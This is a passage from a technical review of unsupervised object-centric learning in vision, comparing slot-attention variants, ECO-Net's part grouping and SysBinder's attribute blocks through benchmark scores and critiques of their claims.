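Training reduces the squared difference between x̂ and the image, and the weights α_j serve as the discovered regions.

Slot attention works well if one vector can describe everything inside one region. A plain red cube needs little more than a colour, a shape, a size and a position, so one slot per object can store a scene of such cubes compactly. On CLEVR6, slot attention reached an ARI of 98.8, level with IODINE and above MONet's 96.2. On Multi-dSprites, another synthetic dataset, it reached 91.3, against 76.7 for IODINE and 90.4 for MONet. These scores leave out background pixels, which helps slot attention because it tends to spread a plain background over all its slots.

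Colour accounts for some of the success on flat shapes. When Locatello and colleagues trained on a version of Multi-dSprites with white shapes on black, the ARI was 69.4. On a greyscale version of CLEVR6 it stayed at 98.5, presumably because shading and material still distinguish the objects. Results also depend on the random start of training. On a third artificial dataset, one of five runs cut the images into stripes. Locatello and colleagues identified that run by its much higher reconstruction error and left it out of the average.

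This kind of decoder handles a photograph of birds among leaves poorly, because it cannot reproduce every leaf from one vector. Splitting the image into zones of similar colour may reduce the pixel error more than separating a brown bird from a brown branch. Locatello and colleagues expected trouble with complicated backgrounds and textures, and later tests on photographs confirmed it.

Those tests mostly use PASCAL VOC, whose photographs typically show one or a few prominent objects, and COCO, which has cluttered everyday scenes. Both collections include object outlines, which serve as ground-truth masks. The usual score is mean best overlap (mBO), which matches each ground-truth mask to the discovered region with the highest IoU and averages those IoUs. The instance version, mBOi, uses one mask per object, and the class version, mBOc, uses one mask for all objects of the same class in an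 image.

The two versions can rank segmentations in opposite orders. If the two birds are the same size and one slot covers both exactly, mBOc is 1 but mBOi is 0.5, because the region is twice the size of either bird. If each bird has its own slot, mBOi is 1 and mBOc is 0.5. Some papers also report mean IoU with one-to-one matching, so that one region cannot count for two birds.

Slot attention trained on pixels scored an mBOi of 17.2 on COCO and 24.6 on PASCAL VOC.

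### Rebuilding features instead of pixels

*Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (2022) introduced DINOSAUR, which keeps slot attention but reconstructs features instead of pixels. A frozen self-supervised encoder from the DINO family computes patch features, slot attention groups them, and a decoder reconstructs them. The loss is the squared error between the original and reconstructed features.

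Patches on the same object tend to have similar features, so a single slot can predict many of a bird's patches fairly well, while a slot that covers half a bird and half a branch predicts both badly. Dividing the image by object is therefore a good way to reduce the error. With a simple decoder, DINOSAUR raised mBOi on COCO from 17.2 to 27.7, and with a transformer decoder it reached 32.3. Much of the improvement comes from the encoder, which had learned which patches go together before slot attention was trained.

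Later models build on this method. SPOT (2024) trains one model, then trains a second to imitate the first one's masks, and varies the order in which the decoder rebuilds the patches. *MUFASA* (Bock, Schüßler and colleagues, 2026) runs slot attention separately on the last four layers of the DINO encoder, pairs up the slots whose regions overlap most, and fuses them. *QASA* (Ouyang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) changes how many slots take part. *When Slots Compete* (Chatzisavvas, Rigas and colleagues, 2026) merges overlapping slots and gives the widest comparison, with scores collected from many earlier papers. The table gives mBOi and mBOc, in that order.

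| Method | Year | COCO | PASCAL VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot attention on pixels | 2020 | 17.2 / 19.2 | 24.6 / 24.9 |
| DINOSAUR, simple decoder | 2022 | 27.7 / 30.9 | 39.5 / 40.9 |
| DINOSAUR, transformer decoder | 2022 | 32.3 / 38.8 | 44.0 / 51.2 |
| SPOT | 2024 | 35.0 / 44.7 | 48.3 / 55.6 |
| SPOT with slot merging | 2026 | 34.8 / 45.2 | 49.4 / 57.4 |
| SPOT with MUFASA | 2026 | 34.8 / 45.5 | 51.3 / 59.8 |
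| QASA | 2026 | 36.7 / 45.5 | 49.7 / 57.9 |
| GLASS | 2025 | 40.8 / 48.7 | 58.9 / 62.2 |
| GLASS with slot merging | 2026 | 41.8 / 50.6 | not reported |

GLASS (guided latent slot diffusion) has the highest scores, but it may not be comparable with the other methods because it trains with extra guidance and uses a diffusion model, a kind of image generator. Three of the people who developed MUFASA also developed GLASS, yet they leave it out of their comparison of unsupervised methods. *Slot-RAE* (2026) also names GLASS, along with a model called CODA, as achieving higher results than its own. Among the methods in the table that clearly learn from images alone, QASA has the best mBOi on COCO, and SPOT with MUFASA has the best on PASCAL VOC.

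Differences of a point or two mean little in this table. Bock and colleagues compute masks from both slot attention and the decoder and report the better score, while Ouyang and colleagues always use the masks from slot attention. Results for the same model also vary between papers. On PASCAL VOC, DINOSAUR with an encoder trained to reconstruct masked images scored an mBOi of 44.4 in Bock and colleagues' tests and 37.8 in Chatzisavvas and colleagues' tests. A newer encoder does not always improve the result. When Bock and colleagues replaced DINO with DINOv2 in SPOT, the mBOi fell from 48.1 to 43.0.

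DINO features also have a weakness, which is that they record what kind of thing a patch shows more clearly than which individual it belongs to, so two birds of the same species have very similar features. Bock and colleagues report that their model tends to put several instances of one class, such as a group of people, into one slot, and they regard this as a general problem of such models. In the photograph of the two birds, a feature-based model may well put both birds into one slot, which still doesn't show which wings belong with which beak.

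### What the decoder leaves for the slot to store

A slot has to store whatever the decoder needs and cannot get elsewhere. The simple decoder in DINOSAUR, a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), receives only a slot and a position in the image. For the decoder to rebuild the left bird in the right place, the slot must store the bird's appearance, position and rough outline.

A transformer decoder rebuilds the patches one at a time, and for each patch it receives the slots and the true features of the patches before it. If the earlier patches show a wing, the next one probably does too, so the decoder needs less detail from the slot. In the extreme case, the decoder predicts every patch from the earlier ones without using the slots, which then learn nothing. SPOT varies the order of the patches to make them harder to predict from the earlier ones alone.

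The choice of decoder strongly affects the results. On COCO, Bock and colleagues found that replacing SPOT's transformer decoder with an MLP lowered its mBOi from 34.7 to 28.4 and its mBOc from 44.3 to 32.4. The drop in mBOc is about twice as large, which fits an observation from the work on DINOSAUR that the MLP decoder separates individual objects better and the transformer gives tighter masks.

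In *Semantic Slots for Video Object-Centric Learning* (August 2026), Sabri, Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether slots are tied to positions in the image. They computed slots from an image, shifted the image sideways, and decoded the original slots for the shifted image. The objects stayed at their old positions with decoders that had no access to the image, but the regions moved with the objects when a transformer decoder received the shifted image's features.

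They then computed slots from the first frame of a video and reused them unchanged for 36 later frames. The mBO fell by 19.5% with the MLP decoder and by 14.7% with another decoder that lacks access to the image, but by only 1.4% with the transformer. Access to the image features explains the difference better than the transformer design does. In a separate comparison on YouTube-VIS, a collection of natural videos, a transformer decoder reached an mBO of 62.8 with these features and 40.0 without them.

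Their model learns only from single images, yet it scored 62.8, well above the 41.5 of the best earlier method for video. It scored 60.8 even with slots frozen after the first frame. Most of the gain comes from the decoder. When Sabri and colleagues put the same decoder into VideoSAUR, an older video model, and kept its video training, its score rose from 31.4 to 59.8. On the two artificial video collections, the mBO rose by about 7 to 8 points, but the ARI for foreground objects stayed slightly below that of the best earlier method.

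The experiments by Sabri and colleagues show that the decoder can use an object's old slot to find it in a new position. This is narrower than their conclusion that these slots are "position-invariant", because a slot may still contain the old position and the decoder may have learned to disregard it. The experiments also reuse slots only on shifted copies of the same image and later frames of the same video, which show the same objects, so they do not establish that a slot from one bird photograph would pick out a bird in an unrelated one.

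Transferable slots also have a drawback. Sabri and colleagues acknowledge that their model can confuse identical objects. Two birds of the same species differ mainly in where they are, so a slot that describes only the appearance of the bird on the left matches the one on the right just as well. Storing position can keep a slot attached to the correct bird, but it also prevents the slot from following a bird that moves.

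### Too many slots or too few

The user chooses the number of slots, K, before training. The photograph contains two birds, a branch and a background, so four slots would be right. With three, two of these must share a slot. With seven, the spare slots can stay nearly empty, as they often did on CLEVR6, but on photographs they usually take part of an object or the background. Splitting a bird into head and body gives the decoder two vectors for the bird instead of one, which lowers the reconstruction error but makes the division into objects worse.

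No single number of slots, K, suits a varied collection of images. Ouyang and colleagues trained a model on COCO with 33 slots and no way of choosing among them, and it scored 25.5 mBOi. SPOT reaches 35.0 with seven slots. The earlier AdaSlot varies the number by learning which slots to use and penalising each one used, but the penalty conflicts with the reconstruction error, which favours more slots. *HSA* (2026) uses a hierarchy of slots to divide a scene at several levels of detail rather than one.

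### Selecting slots by quality

QASA chooses slots without adding a penalty. It gives each slot a quality score based on the shares from step 3. A slot wins a patch if its share of that patch is the largest, and its quality is

Q_j = (sum of its shares over the patches it wins) / (sum of its shares over all patches)

In the three-patch example, A wins patches 1 and 2, and its quality is (0.73 + 0.88) / 2.11, or about 0.76. If B gets the tied third patch, its quality is 0.50 / 0.89, or about 0.56. A slot scores close to 0 if it spreads thinly over the whole image and wins few patches.

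During training, QASA goes through the slots from highest to lowest quality. It skips a slot if more than 70% of its attention falls on patches that the chosen slots already cover, and it stops once the chosen slots cover 80% of the image. On photographs, a patch counts as covered when the chosen slots together have at least half of its attention. The decoder then rebuilds the features almost entirely from the chosen slots. After training, QASA doesn't select slots. It assigns every patch to the slot with the largest share of its attention, and slots with no patches are dropped.

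Most of QASA's improvement comes from ranking slots by quality. On COCO, stopping at 80% coverage without ranking the slots left mBOi at 25.3, about the same as with no selection. Ranking by quality raised it to 35.0, and adding the rule against repeated coverage raised it to 36.7. With an MLP decoder, QASA scored 33.6, compared with 29.5 for MetaSlot and 27.4 for AdaSlot, two earlier MLP-based methods that also adapt the number of slots. On MOVi-C and MOVi-E, artificial scenes built from scanned objects, QASA scores slightly below SPOT. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to the narrower range of object counts in those datasets, which makes a well-chosen fixed K more effective.

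QASA still needs an upper limit on the number of slots. For photographs, Ouyang and colleagues set it to the largest number of annotated masks in an image, plus one for the background. Someone without annotations would have to guess the limit, but the guess need not be accurate, since raising the limit from 30 to 64 on MOVi-E lowered the mBOi only from 39.1 to 38.7.

A slot can have a high quality score even if it covers only part of an object. For example, a slot that covers only the left bird's head, with sharp edges and no attention elsewhere, has a quality of nearly 1.

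### Merging slots that overlap

Chatzisavvas and colleagues start with a fixed number of slots and combine those that attend to the same region. If p_n and q_n are the shares of patch n that two slots hold, their overlap is a soft version of IoU:

overlap(p, q) = Σ_n p_n q_n / Σ_n (p_n + q_n − p_n q_n)

In an example with four patches on a bird and four on a branch, slots A, B and C hold shares of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 of each bird patch, and 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9 of each branch patch. A and B have an overlap of 0.25, and each overlaps C by less than 0.07. These overlaps look low because the shares of each patch add up to 1, which limits the overlap of any two slots to one third.

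The method merges the pair with the largest overlap. The new slot's vector is the average of the two old vectors, weighted by their total shares (0.55 for A and 0.45 for B), and its attention map is the sum of the two old maps. The merged slot holds 0.9 of each bird patch and 0.1 of each branch patch, and its overlap with C is 0.10. Merging continues until the largest overlap falls below a threshold. Chatzisavvas and colleagues derive the threshold from the overlaps observed during training, though the rule varies slightly between collections.

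Merging slots raised DINOSAUR's mBOi on PASCAL VOC from 44.0 to 47.8. Merging them in an already trained model, without retraining, gave 46.0, about half of that gain. Merging also raised mBOc from 51.2 to 55.3, while removing the surplus slots left it at 51.2, so the information in those slots is worth keeping. SPOT gained less, and its mBOi on COCO did not improve. The merged slots also worked better for tasks such as naming the objects in an image.

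The choice of score can make the effect look much larger. Chatzisavvas and colleagues report that merging doubled the foreground ARI on MOVi-E, from 32 to 64, but they do not rely on this score. Foreground ARI ignores the background, so it does not penalise a region that spills far beyond its object, and it favours models that use too few regions.

Merging can also join separate objects. On COCO it raised DINOSAUR's mBOc by 4.0 points but its mBOi by only 0.6, as one would expect if some merges combined two objects of one class and others combined two pieces of one object. Chatzisavvas and colleagues warn that the method can wrongly merge neighbouring or partly hidden objects with similar DINO features, such as the two birds on the branch. It can also leave one object split. If one slot holds the left bird's head and another its body, with a clean border at the neck, the slots barely overlap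 and the method doesn't merge them.

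## How are recurring arrangements of parts grouped into objects and concepts?

When a slot model separates a bird's head from its body, a single photograph provides little evidence for rejoining them, because the two look different and don't overlap. Across many photographs, however, bird heads keep appearing next to bird bodies at about the same angle, while the leaves behind them change. Some methods therefore group parts that repeatedly keep the same spatial relation into one object.

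### Grammars and capsules

The idea of grouping parts into objects is older than deep learning. An And-Or grammar describes an object as a tree with two kinds of node. An And node lists parts that must all be present in certain positions, so a bird's might list a head, a body and a tail. An Or node lists alternatives, such as a head that faces left or right. Stacking simple features in an ordinary network's layers does not produce such a tree. As *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* explains, the parts in a tree are themselves objects, and the same general relation, "is part of", links a beak to a head and a window to a house.

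Capsule networks were designed to learn these relations. A capsule is a group of units that represents one part or object together with its pose, meaning its position, size and rotation. The network uses the pose of each part to predict the pose of the whole it might belong to. If the predictions from an eye and a beak agree on the same head, the network detects a head. Early versions learned from class labels, but stacked capsule autoencoders (2019) did not need them. They describe an image as a set of posed parts, then rebuild that set from a few objects, each of which determines where its parts should lie. GLOM, a later proposal by Geoffrey Hinton, represents an object as an island of neighbouring locations with the same vector.

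A capsule network can classify images well without having found any parts. *SynDaCaTE* (Levi and van der Wilk, 2025) tests for this with artificial images in which lines form characters and characters form words, so every part and its pose are known. It separates finding parts in an image from inferring wholes from those parts. A 2017 capsule network needed more training images than an ordinary convolutional network to classify single objects. When both received features from a network trained to predict the parts, both improved and performed about equally. The capsule network was therefore poor at finding parts and no better than the convolutional network at assembling them. A transformer that takes an unordered set of parts had less than a tenth of the other models' error at inferring wholes, provided it had at least two layers. The study tested only one capsule network, which learned from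 labels, so its results do not directly apply to stacked capsule autoencoders.

### How ECO-Net builds an object

The Explicit Compositional Network (ECO-Net) of Foo and colleagues uses explicit rules for both halves of the task. It works on a batch of two images at a time:

1. Cut each image into small regions with Felzenszwalb's algorithm, an older method that joins neighbouring pixels with similar values. These regions are the parts.
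2. Find the centroid of each part, which is the average position of its pixels. Choose 64 pixels on the part's boundary and store the vectors from the centroid to each of them. These vectors describe the part's shape wherever it lies in the image.
3. Draw an edge between any two parts that touch, and store the offset from one centroid to the other.
4. Pick a part i and find every part j in the batch with a similar shape. If i has a neighbour k and j has a neighbour k′ such that the two offsets are similar and the shapes of k and k′ are similar, put i and k in the same object.
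5. If i or k already belongs to an object, add the other part to it, and merge any other objects that contain either of them.
6. Compare the outline of each finished object with a memory of earlier ones. Add 1 to the count of a matching entry, or create a new entry if nothing matches.

After training, ECO-Net sorts its memory entries by count, so the most frequent objects come first. An entry can hold several views of one object, so it functions partly as an Or node.

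The similarity of two shapes is the average cosine of the angles between corresponding boundary vectors:

sim(i, j) = (1/K) Σ_k (v_ik · v_jk) / (‖v_ik‖ ‖v_jk‖)

Here v_ik is the vector from the centroid of part i to its k-th boundary pixel, and K is 64. Two parts match if their similarity exceeds 0.99, and edges must pass the same threshold.

Suppose the left bird's belly lies 12 pixels to the right of its head and 20 pixels below it, and the right bird's belly lies 13 to the right and 19 below. The cosine between these offsets is 0.998. If the heads and the bellies also match in shape, ECO-Net joins head to belly in each bird. If the right bird faces the other way, with its belly 12 pixels to the left of its head and 20 below, the cosine falls to 0.47, and this pair provides no evidence that heads and bellies belong together. ECO-Net would then have to find a match in the other photograph.

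### Why comparing pairs is enough

In principle, a method could look for recurring arrangements of any size. Two images of ten parts each have 45 possible connections between pairs of parts per image, or 90 in all. Each subset of these connections is a candidate arrangement, so there are 2⁹⁰ candidates, or more than 10²⁷. To find repeats, the method would also have to check whether one arrangement appears inside another. This problem is called subgraph isomorphism, and nobody knows a fast general solution to it.

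ECO-Net avoids this search by assuming that every object is a connected set of neighbouring parts, so it can build a large arrangement from repeated pairs. If the head repeatedly touches the belly and the belly repeatedly touches the tail, ECO-Net puts all three in one object without comparing whole birds. For the two images above, it has to compare only 190 pairs of parts, plus their neighbours.

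Foo and colleagues put the running time at O(M²d²) + O(M² log M) for M parts with at most d neighbours each. They argue that d stays small because the regions of a flat image form a planar graph, one that can be drawn without crossing edges, and parts in such a graph have fewer than six neighbours on average. This gives O(M² log M), but a single part can still have many neighbours, as when a plain sky touches every bird in the picture. Foo and colleagues concede that extreme cases could take O(M⁴).

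That worst case looks too pessimistic for the comparisons themselves. Comparing the neighbours of parts i and j takes dᵢ × dⱼ steps, which adds up over all pairs to at most half the square of the total number of neighbours. That total is below 6M, so there are fewer than 18M² comparisons, even if one region touches all the others.

Foo and colleagues also prove that the procedure is complete, meaning it finds every grouping that satisfies its matching rules, but this doesn't guarantee that the groups are real objects. The assumption that an object's parts are connected can also fail, because a bird's visible head and tail may no longer touch if a branch passes in front of it.

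### Results on rendered scenes and photographs

Foo and colleagues compared ECO-Net with nine other methods on four datasets. Tetrominoes contains Tetris shapes, AbsScene has scenes composed from ten multi-part objects, GSO has realistic renderings of scanned everyday objects, and SKU-110K shows crowded supermarket shelves. Three further tests measure whether ECO-Net recognises partly hidden objects in AbsScene and GSO, and AbsScene objects on 15 new textured backgrounds. The table gives the mean IoU.

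| Test | Best other method | ECO-Net, shape only | ECO-Net, shape and DINO features | ECO-Net without grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrominoes | 95.0 | 100.0 | 57.3 | 40.6 |
| AbsScene | 81.5 | 98.8 | 72.8 | 61.6 |
| GSO | 83.4 | 89.8 | 83.5 | 14.7 |
| SKU-110K | 7.7 | 21.6 | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| PASCAL VOC | 15.5 | not reported | 19.9 | 5.9 |
| COCO | 35.5 | not reported | 49.7 | 6.8 |
| AbsScene, partly hidden | 59.5 | 90.5 | 58.0 | 51.6 |
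| GSO, partly hidden | 76.9 | 83.3 | 79.8 | 25.1 |
| AbsScene, new backgrounds | 64.0 | 95.4 | 60.1 | 31.9 |

Grouping clearly matters, but less than the last column suggests, because ECO-Net deliberately starts from very small regions, which score badly unless they are joined. With settings tuned for each collection, Felzenszwalb's algorithm alone reaches 95.0 on Tetrominoes and 78.2 on AbsScene. Compared with these scores, grouping adds 5 points on Tetrominoes and 21 on AbsScene, rather than 59 and 37.

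ECO-Net's lead on photographs depends on the measure. On COCO, its mean IoU is 14 points above that of the next best method, but its ARI is only 38.9 against 37.5. On PASCAL VOC, its ARI is 19.0 against 17.7. Foo and colleagues shrank the photographs to 128 by 128 pixels and used a multi-object version of COCO from other researchers, so these numbers are not comparable with the slot models' COCO scores. They also present ECO-Net as not needing to know the number of objects, yet they set the number of foreground objects for every method and collection, such as 6 for COCO.

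The test on partly hidden objects favours ECO-Net because it can look up an object's complete outline in memory, which is easier when a collection contains only ten objects. The ground-truth mask includes the hidden part of the object, so a method that outlines the visible part perfectly still loses points. The test on new backgrounds is a fairer comparison. ECO-Net lost about 3 points of mean IoU there, while MaskCut, which segments images by cutting a graph of DINO features, lost about 17.

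Mean IoU does not show whether the discovered groups are too small or too large. *Unsupervised Open-Vocabulary Object Localization in Videos* (2023) introduced a count that does. It compares the box around each slot's region with the boxes around the true objects. A slot counts as part of an object if most of its box lies inside a true box that it does not fill, and as a group of objects if it covers most of several true boxes. The rule for a single object is generous, because a box that covers one bird and half the sky still counts as one object. The count would show whether ECO-Net mostly leaves heads separate from bodies or joins birds to branches.

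### What the matching rule assumes

The formula compares only the directions of the vectors and ignores their lengths, so different shapes can match even at a threshold of 0.99. If the boundary pixels are evenly spaced and start from the same side, a square and a circle have a similarity of about 0.999. Rotation matters much more, and a wing turned by just over 8 degrees no longer matches its original, since the cosine of 8.1 degrees is 0.99. Foo and colleagues also mention a similarity based on inverse distance, which would be sensitive to size.

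Little evidence supports the threshold. Foo and colleagues tried a range of values on two AbsScene images, found that everything from 0.2 to 1 worked, and chose 0.99 because fewer matches take less time. Both images contain the same ten objects, so the test cannot show how well the threshold works on living birds, which turn their heads and fold their wings.

Recurrence within a batch of two images is also a strong requirement. Each Tetrominoes image contains three of 17 shapes, so if the shapes are equally common, a given shape in one image has about a one in six chance of appearing in the other. Over 10,000 batches, every shape appears in both images many times. But if one photograph in a thousand shows a heron, only about one random pair in a million has a heron in both photographs. In 10,000 batches, ECO-Net would probably never be trained on a repeated heron unless one photograph contained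 two.

DINO features partly solve this problem, because two herons in different poses can have similar features. Foo and colleagues use them on photographs from PASCAL VOC and COCO, and report no results there for shape alone. Adding DINO features lowered the score on every other test, which they attribute to features that split the parts of one object inconsistently. The version that scores 100 on Tetrominoes is therefore different from the one that succeeds on photographs, and some of the latter's success may come from what DINO had already learned.

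Parts of different objects can also recur in the same arrangement. If two photographs each show a bird perched near the middle of a similar branch, the branch's centroid lies almost directly below the bird's in both, so ECO-Net could match the offsets and add the branch to the bird. Step 5 spreads such mistakes, because one false link between two birds merges everything attached to either. Accidental repeats are rare in AbsScene because objects change position from image to image, but photographs contain regular arrangements of separate objects, such as riders on horses and cups on saucers.

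Motion could separate some of these cases, because a bird's wings move with it when it leaves a branch. *Unsupervised Discovery of Parts, Structure, and Dynamics* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) used this signal to learn parts and their hierarchy from unlabelled video, by training a model to predict how each part will move next.

### Do people recognise the groups?

Foo and colleagues measured how well a small prediction model could recover an object's properties from its stored representation, but ran no test with people. For the shape of a Tetris piece, ECO-Net's representations explained 98.7% of the variation, compared with 81.8% for the next best method. Foo and colleagues conclude that the representations are disentangled, meaning that separate numbers hold separate properties. The test cannot establish this, because the prediction model receives the whole representation and can combine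 its numbers freely. Colour scores were 100%, although the boundary vectors contain no colour, so the representation must have included something besides shape.

People answered questions about parts in a related benchmark, *PTR* (Hong, Yi and colleagues, 2021). It contains about 70,000 rendered scenes of chairs, tables, beds, refrigerators and carts, and 700,000 generated questions about them. A typical question is how many tables have shelves, and others are about which parts are parallel or whether an object will fall over. Many parts occur in several kinds of furniture, so a model needs a concept of "leg" that covers both chairs and tables.

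Graduate students answered 84.8% of questions correctly, by majority vote among three people. A model using parts that slot attention found without labels scored 45.4%. Always giving the most common answer scored 33.5%, and a simple network using whole-image features scored 52.9%. That network had the advantage of ImageNet pretraining, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of parts. On questions about the type or colour of a part, the slot-based model scored 34.4% and people scored 89.1%.

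Parts can be very useful if they are correct. When Hong and colleagues gave the true masks and attributes to a model that reasons with explicit rules, it answered every basic and arithmetic question correctly, but it still did badly on geometry and stability. The unsupervised parts came from the original 2020 slot attention, and nobody has reported ECO-Net's score on PTR.

### Levels of grouping without graphs

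Slot models can represent nested groups, such as the parts of a bird and the birds in a flock, by using different numbers of slots, without a graph of parts. *HSA* runs three slot attention modules on the same DINOv2 features. On COCO, the modules have 2, 6 and 11 slots, intended for foreground and background, categories, and individual objects respectively. An alignment loss matches each finer slot with the most similar coarser one and pulls the two together. It also penalises coarse slots that have no match.

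None of these levels represents parts, so the model has no part-level result to compare with ECO-Net's. In the photograph of the two birds, its levels would ideally separate the birds and branch from the background, then the birds from the branch, and then the left bird from the right, but no level would represent the wings.

The model also trains with human-drawn masks for 10% of the images, and most of its success comes from them. For individual objects on COCO, it reached an ARI of 47.1, compared with 36.7 for SPOT, which uses no labels. Without masks or alignment, its ARI was 35.2. Adding only alignment raised this to 35.6, while adding only masks raised it to 49.6. Two measurements of the full model, 47.1 and 49.3, differ by more than the 0.4 points that alignment added without masks.

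*HSA* argues that such levels cannot emerge without supervision because people invent category names. The names do require supervision, but a method can group all birds together without knowing the word "bird". The paper's experiments support only the narrower claim that a few masks help a model divide scenes at the levels annotators chose.

The levels also do not always form a proper hierarchy. In one PASCAL VOC photograph, the category level puts all the cyclists in one slot and all the bicycles in another, while the finest level puts each cyclist and their bicycle together in one slot, which does not fit inside either category slot. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* gives a similar example, in which a page of text can be divided into lines or into sentences, but a sentence can begin in the middle of one line and end in the next.

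In *Light Cones For Vision*, Kartik and Shah (2026) include parts and subparts without training on labels. Their model gives each object three slots that share a position but differ in an extra coordinate for the level. It measures distances with a formula from relativity theory, treating this coordinate as time, so that a whole can relate to its parts differently from how they relate to it. They tested the model on small sets of points rather than images. The density of the points in these sets indicates their level.

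The model assigned 48% to 66% of the points to the correct level on three datasets, compared with about 8% for the same design with ordinary distances. Kartik and Shah attribute the 8% to the ordinary version assigning every point to the most common level. But that level contains about 67% of the points, so always choosing it would score about 67%, as good as their best result.

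## How are objects broken down into shared attributes such as colour and shape?

Even a slot that covers the left bird exactly is not a concept, because it describes one bird in one photograph. Colour, shape and position may also each affect every number in the slot's vector, so no particular part of it stands for "striped". A bird that combines a familiar shape with familiar colours in a new way therefore produces an unfamiliar vector, rather than a new arrangement of familiar pieces.

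In *Neural Systematic Binder*, Singh, Kim and Ahn (2022) divide each slot into blocks, each intended to hold one attribute, such as colour. Their method, SysBinder, represents each block using a codebook shared by all objects in all images.

### Dividing a slot into blocks

Each round of SysBinder starts like a round of slot attention, which gives each slot an average of the patch features it attends to. The method then adds three steps:

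1. Cut the average into segments of equal length, one for each block.
2. Update each block from its own segment, using a small network that belongs to that block.
3. Replace each block with a mixture of the vectors in its codebook.

If s is the block, d its length and C₁, …, C_K the entries of its codebook, the last step is

s ← Σ_k w_k C_k, with w_k = exp(s·C_k / √d) / Σ_l exp(s·C_l / √d)

A block is always a weighted average of its codebook's entries, which limits how much it can store. If a block has scores of 4, 1 and 0 for three entries, their weights are about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, so the block becomes almost identical to the first entry. A single codebook for all combinations of eight colours and three shapes would have to distinguish 24 cases, while separate codebooks for colour and shape need to distinguish only eight and three.

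SysBinder learns by reconstructing images, and its training does not specify which attribute each block should represent. Singh and colleagues examined what the trained blocks represent by collecting the same block from many objects and clustering the vectors. On simple rendered scenes, clustering one block grouped the objects by colour, another by shape and another by position. On scenes with textured objects, clustering one block grouped all the spheres together, although their surfaces looked very different. Swapping the colour blocks of two objects and decoding the result exchanged their colours without changing their shapes.

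### Scoring how well attributes are separated

To measure the separation, Singh and colleagues adapted three scores called disentanglement, completeness and informativeness (DCI). They match each slot to a true object using IoU, then train one classifier per attribute to predict its label, such as "red", from the slot. Informativeness is the average accuracy of these classifiers. The classifiers also show how much each prediction depends on each block, and the other two scores use these importances:

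- Disentanglement is high if each block matters for only one attribute. For a block, let p_k be the share of its importance that goes to attribute k, out of K attributes. Its score is 1 + Σ_k p_k log_K p_k.
- Completeness is high if each attribute depends on only one block. For an attribute, let q_m be the share of its importance that comes from block m, out of M blocks. Its score is 1 + Σ_m q_m log_M q_m.

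Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the overall figures are weighted averages. In the following example with three attributes and four blocks, two blocks share the information about colour, and one block holds both shape and position.

| Importance for | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Shape | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
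| Position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Disentanglement | 1 | 1 | 0.37 | unused | |

Overall disentanglement is 0.58 and completeness is 0.83. Informativeness could still be perfect, because a classifier can predict shape from block 3 even if position is stored there too.

All three scores need the objects' masks and a label for every attribute of every object. Simulators can generate these automatically, but ordinary photographs come without them. As in the tests of Bau and colleagues, a unit gets no credit for an attribute that is missing from the labels.

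Singh and colleagues tested SysBinder on three versions of CLEVR, a collection of rendered scenes. CLEVR-Easy varies colour, shape and position. CLEVR-Hard adds material and size and has 137 colours, and CLEVR-Tex covers objects and backgrounds with 57 realistic materials. On CLEVR-Easy and CLEVR-Hard, SysBinder scored nearly twice as high as earlier slot models on disentanglement and completeness. On CLEVR-Tex, every earlier model except SLATE failed completely.

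Without the codebooks, disentanglement and completeness fell sharply, while informativeness and the division into objects stayed about the same. The information in the slots was therefore about the same but less neatly arranged. The attributes also separated much less well with the simple decoder from the original slot attention.

### From blocks to concepts that a person can edit

A SysBinder block is still a mixture, so it can take infinitely many values. *Neural Concept Binder* (Stammer, Wüst and colleagues, 2024) converts each block into a symbol. It runs a trained SysBinder on many images, collects the vectors of each block and clusters them with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups without needing their number in advance. For each cluster it stores a few representative vectors and a symbol such as A3, which means cluster 3 of block A. Each block of a new object then gets the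 symbol of the nearest stored vector, so the object is described by at most 16 symbols instead of 2,048 numbers.

A person can find out what A3 means by looking at the objects that carry it, by comparing them with the objects in another cluster, or by putting A3 into a different object and decoding the image to see what changes. The clusters are easy to correct because they are stored in a list. If two clusters both mean purple, the person gives them the same symbol. Deleting a cluster removes its stored vectors, and its objects then take the symbol of the nearest remaining cluster. A person can add a missing concept by storing vectors from objects that show it.

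To check how much information the symbols keep, Stammer and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the objects' attributes from them, using 20 to 2,000 labelled examples. The table gives its accuracy in per cent.

| Input to the classifier | CLEVR-Easy, 2,000 examples | CLEVR-Easy, 20 examples | CLEVR, 2,000 examples | CLEVR, 20 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SysBinder blocks | 99.8 | 64.9 | 98.9 | 79.1 |
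| Nearest entry in SysBinder's codebooks | 92.5 | 62.6 | 86.2 | 49.8 |
| Neural Concept Binder symbols | 99.0 | 94.2 | 97.3 | 88.6 |

The symbols are nearly as good as the full vectors when there are many labelled examples, and much better when there are 20, presumably because the clustering has already grouped objects that share an attribute. If all green objects share a symbol, one labelled green object is enough to identify that symbol as green. Choosing the nearest entry in SysBinder's own codebooks works less well, so the separate clustering step matters.

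A harder test replaces the digits of a Sudoku with pictures of objects. Every "1" might be a yellow sphere, and the solver must learn this from up to ten example pictures per digit. One wrong digit can make a puzzle unsolvable. If a puzzle showed 30 objects and errors were independent, the solver would need to identify about 97.7% of objects correctly to solve half the puzzles. With ten examples per digit, it solved about 50% of the puzzles using the Neural Concept Binder's symbols, about 61% using a slot model trained with attribute labels, and none using SysBinder's codebook entries.

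Stammer and colleagues then had two reviewers, GPT-4 and a simulated human, look at example images for each cluster and decide which clusters to merge or delete. GPT-4's changes helped when the solver had few examples but hurt when it had more. GPT-4 described the objects inconsistently and so removed or merged too much. The simulated human's changes helped considerably, especially with few examples. Because this reviewer was simulated, the experiment shows what good corrections could achieve, but not whether people would make them.

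Some of the concepts also look hard to read. Stammer and colleagues trained a classifier on the symbols and translated its rules into words. The rule for large grey cubes combined five symbols. Three meant grey, one meant "red or grey" and one meant large, so grey is spread over four blocks. They summarise the rule as "a large gray object", which leaves out the cube shape. The rules for the other two classes also lack one of the three attributes in the class description. The classifier may not have needed the missing attributes to tell the classes apart, but without them the rules define each class incompletely.

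### Adding and subtracting attributes

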